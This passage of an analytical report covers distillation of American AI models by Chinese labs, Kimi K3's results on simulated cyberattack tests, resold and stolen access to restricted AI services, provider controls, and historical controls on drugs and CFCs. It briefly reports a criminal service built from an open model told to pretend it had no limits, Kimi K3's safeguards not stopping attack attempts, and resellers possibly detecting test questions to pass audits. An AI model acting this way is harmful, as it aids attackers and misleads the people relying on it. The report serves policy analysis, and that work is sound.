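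Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly named six companies: the four in the table, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they alleged Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable, to train Kimi K3 and an earlier model. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

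DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million had persuaded many investors that a leading model could be built cheaply. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also challenged this figure, saying it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. If the agencies are right, the figure reflects the cost of following a leading developer, which is much lower than the cost of developing a leading model first.

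As of mid-October, the United States had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Editing the earlier part of a conversation can help users extract Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic had meanwhile changed its service to prevent such edits.

### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

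Hardly anyone denies that Chinese companies distil American models, but people disagree about what would happen if those companies had to stop. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any particular company.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect of distillation has been "oversold". In this view, answers from a leading model give a new model an excellent start in learning to reason, but most of the progress comes from elsewhere and would continue without them. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* makes a similar prediction, but adds that losing distillation would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most. Large technology companies have plenty of their own data, and a Chinese industry would emerge to sell training data to the rest.

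It is also hard to tell who copied whom. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, and easier to work with than Claude or ChatGPT. A company can therefore distil a rival's open model without using an American service. This weakens the claim that open-weight models are merely copies of Claude, though the open teacher may itself have learned from Claude. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of this kind of spread, in which a few companies extract abilities and others take them from published methods and weights. Sanctions on the original distillers would do little to stop the later copies.

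Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to expect a lot of copying. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with enormous computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. It would therefore be surprising if companies with fewer chips kept pace through better ideas alone. But the copying need not be distillation, because these companies can also copy ideas from papers and former colleagues.

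The most direct evidence dates from late November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that increasingly effective defences against distillation were part of the reason. If this is true, Z.AI relied on distillation enough that these defences helped delay its most important product. It evidently did not depend on distillation entirely, since on November 23 it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

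The next year will be a poor test of the defences, because new American limits on remote computing power took effect in the same month that the defences changed. Otherwise, a collapse in Chinese progress would support the three agencies, and a brief pause would support the sceptics. Z.AI's launch may slip into 2027 because of the limits, and Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Anthropic argues that the two restrictions reinforce each other, because large-scale distillation also takes chips. It may well be right, but this will make their separate effects very hard to measure.

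### Kimi K3 against the closed models

However Moonshot built it, Kimi K3 is the clearest case of an ability reaching the public through an open release. The company announced the model on July 16, 2026, and later published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers tried the model on two tasks before the weights were released.

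In one task using 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing. It still made partial progress and scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model.

The other task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
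|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

The single success matters more than the average because an attacker who can run the model as often as he likes needs only one attempt to work. At a success rate of one in ten, ten independent attempts give him a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give him 90 percent. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders, no alarms and a deliberate way in. In a real company, the nine failures might well have alerted somebody.

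The closed models ran without their safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table implies. For a criminal, the gap between the open model and the closed ones may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Distillation could explain part of Kimi K3's weakness with browser flaws. The public versions of the closed models have safeguards against this kind of work, so they yield few examples to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, safeguards on a hosted model also make its imitators slower to acquire the dangerous ability, a benefit developers seldom mention.

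### The lag in months

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open-weight model, finding the closed model that performed equally well when it came out, and counting the time between the two release dates.

| Estimate | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |

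The British institute's figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model. AISI's tests through most of 2025 had shown open-weight models lagging by 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rates the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. These estimates do not show a clear trend over 2026, because the difference between 4 and 7 months could easily come from the choice of tests.

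Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public but 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for new problems.

AISI also cautions that its result may not carry over to the latest closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and the open-weight models in its study matched only the models from before the jump. With a steady six-month lag, open-weight models would have reached that ability in October. By the end of that month, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes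 that had been published but not yet shipped to users. That is alarming, but a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, whereas Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws by itself.

The published lag is also a minimum, because the actual lag grows until a better open-weight model appears. If an open-weight model matches a closed one that is 4 months old, and no better open model appears for another 6 months, the lag grows to 10 months. Moonshot fears it might have to wait a year between major releases. If every Chinese company had to wait that long, the lag could reach 16 months.

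Open-weight models cost less to run, so their users can afford more attempts, which makes up for some of the difference in ability. AISI paid about $85 for a long attack run with either of two Claude models. At list prices, the same amount of text would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model got less far.

### When theft matters most

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) combines theft, distillation, resale and open releases in a simple model. It assumes that the routes are independent and that each gives someone an adequate substitute for a restricted model at a constant yearly rate. The rates then add up, and the average wait for a substitute is 1 divided by their sum.

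Suppose a buyer would wait on average five years for stolen weights, two years for a distilled model and one year for a good enough open release. The yearly rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.7, so the average wait for the first of these is about seven months. If the developer made theft impossible, at enormous expense, the sum would fall to 1.5 and the average wait would rise by about a month, to eight months.

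These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on what counts as adequate. A state that wants the abilities of today's best model before its rivals can prepare for them cannot use an open release that is six months behind or a distilled model that lacks the crucial skill. Theft may be its only route. In the example, that would mean waiting five years, or forever if security were perfect. The routes are also less independent than the formula assumes, because open-weight developers distil closed models and a shortage of chips slows both distillers and thieves.

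## Resold access to restricted AI services

Most people who want a restricted model want its answers and have no use for its weights, so a reseller with an account can get them what they need. A farmer who buys smuggled seed can plant, save or sell it, but a customer of a resold AI service never possesses the model and has only the answers he has already received.

### Who sells to whom

Qian describes the Chinese trade in Claude as three layers of businesses, most of which never deal with one another directly. Suppliers at the top collect accounts in bulk, buy other people's unused allowances, or handle payments abroad. Resellers in the middle run the software that forwards requests, take payment in yuan, spread customers across many accounts, and replace the accounts that Anthropic closes. Chinese developers call these resellers' services transfer stations. The resellers' customers include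 companies that route internal work through the service, app makers who build it into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that some of these businesses may commit crimes such as credit card theft, while others only break a provider's terms of service. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down one reseller, the suppliers and customers can find another. Gujarat's cotton seed growers regrouped similarly after the government forced out Navbharat.

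Starting a service is also easy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resale services, 11 of which ran on versions of the same free software. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Chinese law helps keep the businesses small, because officials usually ignore minor unregistered AI services, but large ones face a bigger risk.

Resellers advertise on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, but Dagher, Xiao and Feldman found them taking payment through just two Chinese systems, WeChat and Alipay. This makes payment a possible place to intervene, but the Chinese government, which could order both systems to stop, has shown little interest in doing so. Resellers could also turn to cryptocurrency, which 40 of the 100 services surveyed in Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain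 Access to U.S. Models* (2026) accepted.

### How large is the trade?

The widely repeated figures are poorly sourced. The Information's count of six resellers among roughly 30 tenants of the Beijing building came from one occupant. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) says that tens of thousands of such businesses exist nationwide, but its source is a South Korean newspaper's account of The Information's article. The nationwide figure might be right if it includes everyone who resells a few subscriptions.

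Qian notes that Singapore led the world in use of Claude per person in April 2026, and suggests that Chinese customers connecting through the city explain part of this. They probably do, but Singapore is also rich and full of technology companies, so we can't work out the number of these customers from its ranking.

Zhang and colleagues examined papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used hosted language models and had published their code. Of these, 21 (23 percent) used at least one resale service. By December 2025 the team had traced the 17 services to 187 papers, mostly by authors in China and other places where the providers restrict access. Researchers who publish their code are not typical customers, but the result shows that using resold access had become routine in at least one respectable profession.

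Chainalysis also found that payments from cryptocurrency wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after an American company releases a new model. Customers may want the newest model quickly, but Chainalysis says it cannot confirm the cause from its data. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Its data also exclude everyone who pays in yuan.

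### Why resold access is so cheap

Smuggled AI chips sell for more than the official price, but resold access to Claude usually costs 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic charges. Resellers typically charge 1 yuan, or about 15 US cents, for use that would officially cost $1. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a column based on The Information's report, gives the price as 10 percent of the official one.

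Resellers of AI access rarely pay the official price, and some don't deliver what they sell. Chip smugglers, by contrast, have to buy every chip and pay to hide it. Qian's sources describe three ways for resellers to make money from one customer, which they call "eating three meals from one fish."

Resellers' simplest method is to buy access below the official price. They collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives to new accounts, use discounts meant for companies and universities, or split one subscription among several people. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost them almost nothing. Anthropic's most expensive personal plan costs a flat $200 a month, but the same use can cost far more when a customer pays by the token. A reseller who charges 15 percent of the official price recovers the $200 once customers have used tokens officially worth about $1,333. If the plan allows $3,000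 of use, he can take in $450.

The customer may also get less than he paid for. A reseller can send a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and relabel the answer. He can also increase the number of tokens, sometimes without meaning to. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, because it can reuse earlier calculations. When a reseller moves a customer from one account to another, the model has to process the same text again, and the provider charges the full rate.

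A reseller's discount can be much smaller than it looks if the reseller loses the saving on reused text. Suppose a programming job would cost $1 if the model processed everything afresh, but Anthropic charges a tenth of the price for the 80 percent of the text that is reused. The job then officially costs 28 cents. A reseller who loses all of that saving charges 15 percent of the full dollar, or 15 cents, so the customer saves 46 percent rather than 85 percent.

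Resellers' remaining source of income is the record of what customers ask and what the model answers. Several Chinese developers say resellers make their real profit from this record and offer cheap access only to attract customers, though Qian could not verify this. The record could be used for distillation. It can also contain a company's code and private information, and some developers warn that it could lead to fraud or blackmail.

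A lower official price for Claude would do little to shrink this trade, because Anthropic refuses to sell to these customers at any price. Raising the resellers' costs is more promising. Anthropic could end free credits and charge heavy subscribers by the token, which would remove two of the cheapest sources of supply. Both changes would also annoy many lawful customers, who save money through free credits and flat prices.

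### What the customer gets

Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, ran the audit behind the Gemini scores that Qian quotes. They tested only three of the 17 services, labelled A, E and H, which they chose for their popularity and range of models. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models on each and compared the answers with those from the official services.

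To identify a model, the researchers asked it a set of chosen questions and compared its answering style with that of known models. This "fingerprint" did not match the advertised model in 11 of the 24 cases. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged only 3 percent of honest services. That rate would produce about one false alarm in 24 cases, so chance errors cannot explain most of the 11 mismatches.

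| Model the customer ordered | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
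| DeepSeek-Chat | Older DeepSeek version | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat |

Four of the 11 mismatches do not look like cheating, because the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which a dishonest seller has little reason to supply. In the other seven, the customer seems to have received something worse.

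Fingerprinting suggested that the "GPT-5" sold by two of the services was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that should do far worse than GPT-5 on hard mathematics. Yet when the team gave these services competition problems, the scores were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official ones. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent some requests to the real GPT-5. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes two ways a seller could mix models like this. The seller could substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise test questions and save the real model for them. A customer who sees only text cannot easily detect either method.

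The drop from 84 to 37 percent on the medical exam is also hard to interpret. Qian presents it as an example of model swapping, but the fingerprint matched the right model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. But reasoning should matter even more in competition mathematics, where a statistical test detected no difference between the resold answers and the genuine ones. The three services' answers matched the official answers on almost exactly the same share of the medical questions, so the services may have shared a supplier whose settings were wrong.

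The services also differed a lot. On mathematics and science, service E's scores averaged only about 3 percent below the official ones, while service A's averaged about 10 percent below. Service A still charged the full official price for the supposed GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across all 24 combinations, price did not predict how much worse the answers were, though 24 is a small number for such a test.

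Customers have responded much as retatrutide buyers did. Websites now offer to test whether a service supplies the model it advertises, and some resellers display badges showing that they passed. Like a laboratory certificate for a vial, a badge covers only what was tested, and the reseller can switch models the next day. By the time the team finished its paper, four of the 17 services had closed.

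### "Hacker AI"

Quality can be even worse in a black market. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied services that criminals advertise as unrestricted AI. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that access costs $60 to $700. The researchers examined the leaked code of one service and found an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral, instructed to pretend it had no limits.

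The service was advertised as able to scan computers automatically for weak points and create viruses that rewrite themselves. It could do neither, and mostly summarised public articles on computer security. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

One leaked service may not be typical. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot for criminals that was reselling Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many criminals also use AI without paying for a specially branded service. The Russian researchers collected 55 documented cases of attackers using AI in cyberattacks, including to write malicious code and sort through stolen data. The fake service is therefore better evidence that criminals cheat one another than that they lack useful AI.

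### Stolen accounts

Some sellers steal the access they offer, a crime security researchers call LLM-jacking (an LLM is a large language model). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that such attacks had increased markedly that year. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, underground markets were selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 percent off, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6.

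Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, puts some victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the victims included banks, shops and transport companies on several continents, and that some ran up more than $100,000 in a single day. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026) describes the worst case, in which thieves sold unlimited use for $60 while one victim received a bill of nearly $1 million for half a million requests in eight hours. That is about $2 a request, which suggests long programming jobs or documents rather than short questions.

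These are probably extreme cases, because Google's investigators see the companies that needed help. But they explain why the discounts are so large. A reseller who shares out a subscription eventually reaches its usage limit, but a thief can keep selling stolen access until someone notices. The victim pays for every request, so a customer who pays the thief $60 can cost the victim thousands of times that amount.

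Theft on this scale is also easier to detect than ordinary resale, because the victim gets the bill. A spending limit on the account would cap both the victim's loss and the thief's supply. Hultquist warns, though, that a company new to AI may mistake a sudden jump in costs for normal growth. He adds that criminals and state hackers break into companies' servers and run their own models there at the owner's expense. This could help someone who has a model's weights but lacks the chips to run it.

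### What the provider still controls

Monsanto depended on other companies' grain mills to collect its royalties in Brazil, but every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the provider itself runs or rents. The provider can therefore do several things that a seed company cannot.

| What the provider can do | Can a seed company do this after a sale? | What limits it when someone resells access |
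|---|---|---|
| Record every request | No | The provider sees the reseller's account, not the customer |
| Close an account | It can refuse future sales, but the farmer keeps the seed | The reseller opens or buys another account |
| Change the model | No | Very little; the change reaches resold access too |
| Switch the model off | No | Nothing, though a reseller can sell another model under its name |

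Records are useful even without the customer's name. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across many conversations, once exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, and Anthropic closed them. Qian doubts that Clio would catch a careful attacker who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and sends them through different accounts. She is probably right about a single attack, but a reseller that serves thousands of people cannot easily make all their traffic look like one customer's.

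Providers most often respond to resold access by closing accounts, and sellers have adapted. According to Qian, suppliers can replace a closed account within hours. Some sellers of stolen access promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account, which suggests that new accounts cost them little.

But resellers still have to pay to replace closed accounts. Suppose an account costs a reseller $40 and brings in $10 a day after other expenses. If it lasts 30 days, replacing it costs him $1.33 a day and he keeps most of his profit. If the provider finds it in 10 days, the cost rises to $4 a day. At three days, it is $13.33, and he loses money unless he raises his price. In the model of one buyer and one seller, closures are part of l, the expected loss to enforcement. The provider can deter resale even if it misses some accounts, as long as it closes the others quickly enough that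 resold access is no longer worth its price.

The discounts Qian found suggest that Anthropic was still far from this point in the spring of 2026. They are not conclusive, since a reseller can also keep his price down by substituting a cheaper model. By October there were some signs of pressure. IANS reports that resellers had turned to more elaborate arrangements, such as setting up foreign companies to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. A company contract should take longer to replace than a personal account, so Anthropic can disrupt a reseller more by ending one, if it finds out who is behind it.

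Closing accounts also works better against customers who need a lot of access. A company that wants millions of answers has to keep many accounts open for weeks, which gives the provider time to find them. A criminal who needs help with one task may finish before the provider notices. Chip shortages likewise hinder large users more than small ones, so neither account closures nor chip controls are well suited to stopping a few dangerous people.

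### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the United States required a licence for foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models worldwide, which was the most drastic use of its control. The government ended the controls on June 30, and foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, but Mythos 5 remained available only to selected partners.

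The withdrawal shows that a provider has much more control than a seed regulator. India's regulator abandoned its order to burn Gujarat's illegal cotton within two weeks, while Anthropic could cut off access without sending out officials or relying on customers to cooperate. Resellers lost the models along with everyone else because they could only forward requests to a service that no longer answered them. Any reseller who still claimed to offer Fable 5 during the shutdown must have been selling something else, so a worldwide shutdown also makes substitution easy to detect.

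The episode also shows how crude this control is. The order concerned foreigners, but a customer's location doesn't reveal their nationality, and a company's account may serve employees from many countries. Anthropic therefore had to choose between serving everyone and serving no one. Resellers also depend on the provider not knowing who is actually using its service.

Switching a model off for everyone also does too much harm to be used often. The provider loses its income from the model, and lawful customers lose a tool they may have built their work around. A government that wanted to stop resale in Beijing would be unlikely to ask a company to cut off customers in New York for three weeks. Even after a shutdown, customers would keep the answers they had already saved, including any that a rival had collected for training.

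The three weeks without Fable 5 may also have a longer-term downside, because they gave foreign companies and governments a reason to invest in models that no American order can switch off. Dependence on GPS similarly led other powers to build their own satellite navigation. Open-weight models already offer this independence, though they lag behind. A provider that withdraws a model therefore partly undermines its own power to do so, since each withdrawal makes customers more interested in alternatives.

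### Models for selected partners

Restricting Mythos 5 to selected partners avoids some of these problems. Anthropic knows who the partners are, so it can remove one without affecting the others, and it can ask a partner about unusual requests. A reseller cannot open another account, because the public cannot buy one. However, many people with good uses for the model, such as programmers who want to find flaws in their own software, cannot get it either.

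The resellers that Qian and the CISPA team studied sell access to generally available models, such as Claude Opus and GPT-5. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, an Anthropic model that ordinary customers could also buy. We would expect this pattern if a short customer list makes resale much harder. The pattern is weak evidence that nobody has misused Mythos 5, though, because someone who had gained access to it would have good reason to keep quiet, and a partner might not notice.

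A leak is most likely to come through a partner, since authorised users leaked both LLaMA and Miqu, and Google's investigators have found thieves using companies' AI accounts. A thief who stole a partner's account could use the restricted model under the name of a partner Anthropic trusts. But the thief would not have the weights, and so would lose access to the model as soon as Anthropic or the partner discovered the theft.

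## Controls that held, and what they had in common

Illegal cotton seed, smuggled soybeans and unapproved weight-loss drugs spread widely despite the law. A few other restricted goods nearly disappeared, including a popular sleeping pill and the gas that once cooled most American cars. A control has held if use fell far and stayed low for years, even if some trade continued. Prohibition probably fails this test, because by the time it ended Americans seem to have been drinking more than half as much as they did before it began.

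### Methaqualone

American doctors began prescribing methaqualone, best known by the brand name Quaalude, in the mid-1960s as an alternative to barbiturates, an older class of sleeping pill. By the late 1970s teenagers were taking it with alcohol to get high. *The Quaalude Lesson*, from the American television series *Frontline*, reports that by 1981 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) thought 80 to 90 percent of world production went into the illegal trade.

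Gene Haislip, then the DEA's third-ranking official, told Frontline that he noticed the problem when agents seized 7 tons in three or four weeks, about as much as American factories legally made in a year. The tablets were counterfeits from Colombia, but nobody in Colombia made the powder inside them, so Haislip set out to find the factories that did.

Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs* draws on an unpublished memoir. In 1980, customs officers in the Colombian port of Barranquilla seized four tonnes of powder that a Hamburg broker had bought from a Hungarian state-owned company. A month later, they seized more than 750 kilograms from China.

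Haislip took his evidence to Budapest in January 1981 and asked Hungary to stop producing methaqualone. Hungary was the world's largest producer but did not use the drug at home, and it agreed within days. China, whose output had grown from 4 tonnes in 1979 to 36 in 1980, put him off for more than a year. Haislip then wrote a memo about China's role, which the US government had been keeping secret, and the memo reached a famous newspaper columnist. After the press covered the story widely, China announced new limits on methaqualone exports on October 18, 1982. Haislip also persuaded West Germany and Austria to cut off supplies. By the time Congress banned the prescription version in 1984, the drug had almost disappeared from the American market.

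#### Did users just switch drugs?

Much of this account comes from Haislip, who had reason to favor his own plan. As a check, the table gives the percentage of American high-school seniors who had used each drug in the past year without a doctor's orders.

| Drug | 1981 | 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Barbiturates | 6.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Tranquilizers | 8.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
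| Cocaine | 12.4 | 11.6 | 5.3 |

Seniors' use of barbiturates and tranquilizers also fell, which suggests that they did not simply replace methaqualone with similar drugs. Some users may still have switched while others gave up drugs altogether, which would not be visible in the totals. Cocaine use rose briefly, to 13.1 percent in 1985. Frontline reports that doctors were already choosing other sleeping pills because Quaalude had a bad reputation, which would have left fewer legal pills to divert.

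A better rival explanation is that young Americans were losing interest in sedatives generally. Use of barbiturates and tranquilizers fell by about a quarter between 1981 and 1984. If methaqualone use had fallen at the same rate, 5.7 percent of seniors would have used it in 1984 instead of 3.8 percent. The general trend might therefore explain about half of the early decline. The other half is consistent with the loss of supply, though the figures cannot separate the effect of Haislip's diplomacy from that of the domestic restrictions. The DEA had been cutting American production quotas every year since the 1970s, according to Points, a blog by historians of drugs.

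#### Why nobody replaced the powder

Frontline overstates how hard methaqualone was to make. It says only a few large manufacturers could do it, but it also mentions illegal laboratories in the United States. Confirm Biosciences' *Methaqualone Addiction & Abuse* says counterfeiters in South Africa and India were still making the tablets in 2005, though it is a drug-testing company's web page and so a weak source.

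More likely, the traffickers could have replaced the factories but didn't think it was worth the trouble. A Quaalude tablet contained about 300 milligrams of the drug, so the 20 million tablets the DEA thought were on American streets in 1980 needed about six tonnes of powder. A secret laboratory making that much would have been hard to run and hide. Haislip suspected some of the Colombian traffickers also sold cocaine, in which case they already had another profitable product.

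A blocked supply of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is easier to replace. Two milligrams can kill, so traffickers can supply a large market with very little of the drug. China stopped exporting finished fentanyl in 2019, and American deaths fell for several months. Traffickers then shipped the ingredients to Mexico and made the drug there. Deaths reached nearly 78,000 in the year to June 2023, according to Domino Theory, before falling by almost half by September 2025. Chinese action against ingredient sellers may have contributed to that fall, because fentanyl also became scarcer in Canada, which has very different drug policies but depends on the same Chinese ingredients.

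### Refrigerants

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that governments later tightened, required rich countries to stop almost all production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

The gap between these deadlines gave smugglers a legal supply. CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in Mexico or India and $13 to $20 on the American black market, according to Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling*. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by EIA, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, cites an official estimate that smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994–95. Much of it came from Russia. Smugglers declared it as cargo in transit to Latin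 America or labelled new gas as recycled gas, which was legal to import.

Most of the illegal CFCs went into car air conditioners. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) reports that converting an older car to a legal refrigerant cost $200 to $800. Garages could therefore attract customers by refilling the old system with cheap smuggled gas. Large companies mostly stayed away because illegal CFCs often contained impurities that could damage expensive equipment, and because they had more to lose. EPA's *Ozone Depleting Substances Black Market* warns that customs officers can seize smuggled gas even from someone who bought it from a reputable dealer.

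#### Substitutes and trade rules

The treaty's negotiators could not count on good substitutes. DuPont, the main American producer, had abandoned most of its research on them by the early 1980s and resumed it in 1986, when international limits looked likely. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The United States closed much of this gap by taxing CFCs. The tax reached $5.35 a pound in 1995 and roughly tripled the price of many of them.

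The tax on CFCs made smuggling more profitable, since an illegal seller could charge nearly the taxed price without paying the tax. But it also pushed lawful buyers toward equipment that did not need CFCs, which left smugglers with fewer future customers. DeSombre predicted in 2000 that black-market demand would disappear as old car air conditioners wore out.

Governments also made smuggling harder. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 people were convicted or pleaded guilty in the United States, and officials seized 900 tonnes of CFCs, according to EIA. That is 12 percent of the lowest estimate of the amount smuggled in 1994–95 alone, so seizures cannot have stopped most of the smuggling, though the prison sentences may have deterred others. In 1997 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. An international fund later paid China to close its CFC plants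 by 2007, three years early.

Meanwhile, the smugglers found new customers in developing countries. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the industry association EFCTC, cites a United Nations estimate that they were bringing in up to 14,000 tonnes a year in 2006. The trade had continued for a decade after the American ban, mostly in places where old equipment still needed CFCs.

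#### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. The amount in the air should then have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly, and in 2018 scientists reported that somebody was probably making it again.

Scientists could detect new CFC-11 emissions from air samples alone. The atmosphere destroys a roughly known share of its CFC-11 each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, describes how scientists made the global estimate using two networks with 13 remote stations.

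Researchers needed stations closer to the source to find it. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains that stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded bursts of polluted air. Researchers used weather data to trace the air to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

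| Period | World, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| From 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

China began a nationwide crackdown after the discovery and closed at least one illegal CFC-11 factory, according to EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018). Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, suggest that the scientists' reports and the Chinese response may have prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Their caution is justified because production in eastern China was falling during 2017–18, so part of the decline may have preceded the news.

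Eastern China accounts for about 60 percent of the worldwide fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations nearby. NOAA says emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been with full compliance. Some of this excess will continue for years as gas leaks from illegally made foam.

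Even so, the control held. The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling throughout the violation. But the illegal production probably went on for about five years before anyone reported it publicly, and the stations could detect only gas that had escaped. By 2019, an estimated 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 was sealed inside eastern China's buildings and equipment than before 2013.

### Methamphetamine precursors

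A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished drug. Methamphetamine makers used the precursors ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also in cold medicines. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made the two chemicals, so Haislip expected to repeat his earlier success against methaqualone.

A US law that took effect in 1989 controlled the bulk chemicals but, after drug companies objected, exempted medicines that contained them. Haislip later called the exemption a mistake. Traffickers first turned to foreign suppliers, who shipped 70 tonnes of ephedrine to Mexico in little more than a year. They then turned to ephedrine tablets, which the exemption covered.

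In mid-1995 the US government shut down major suppliers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the results:

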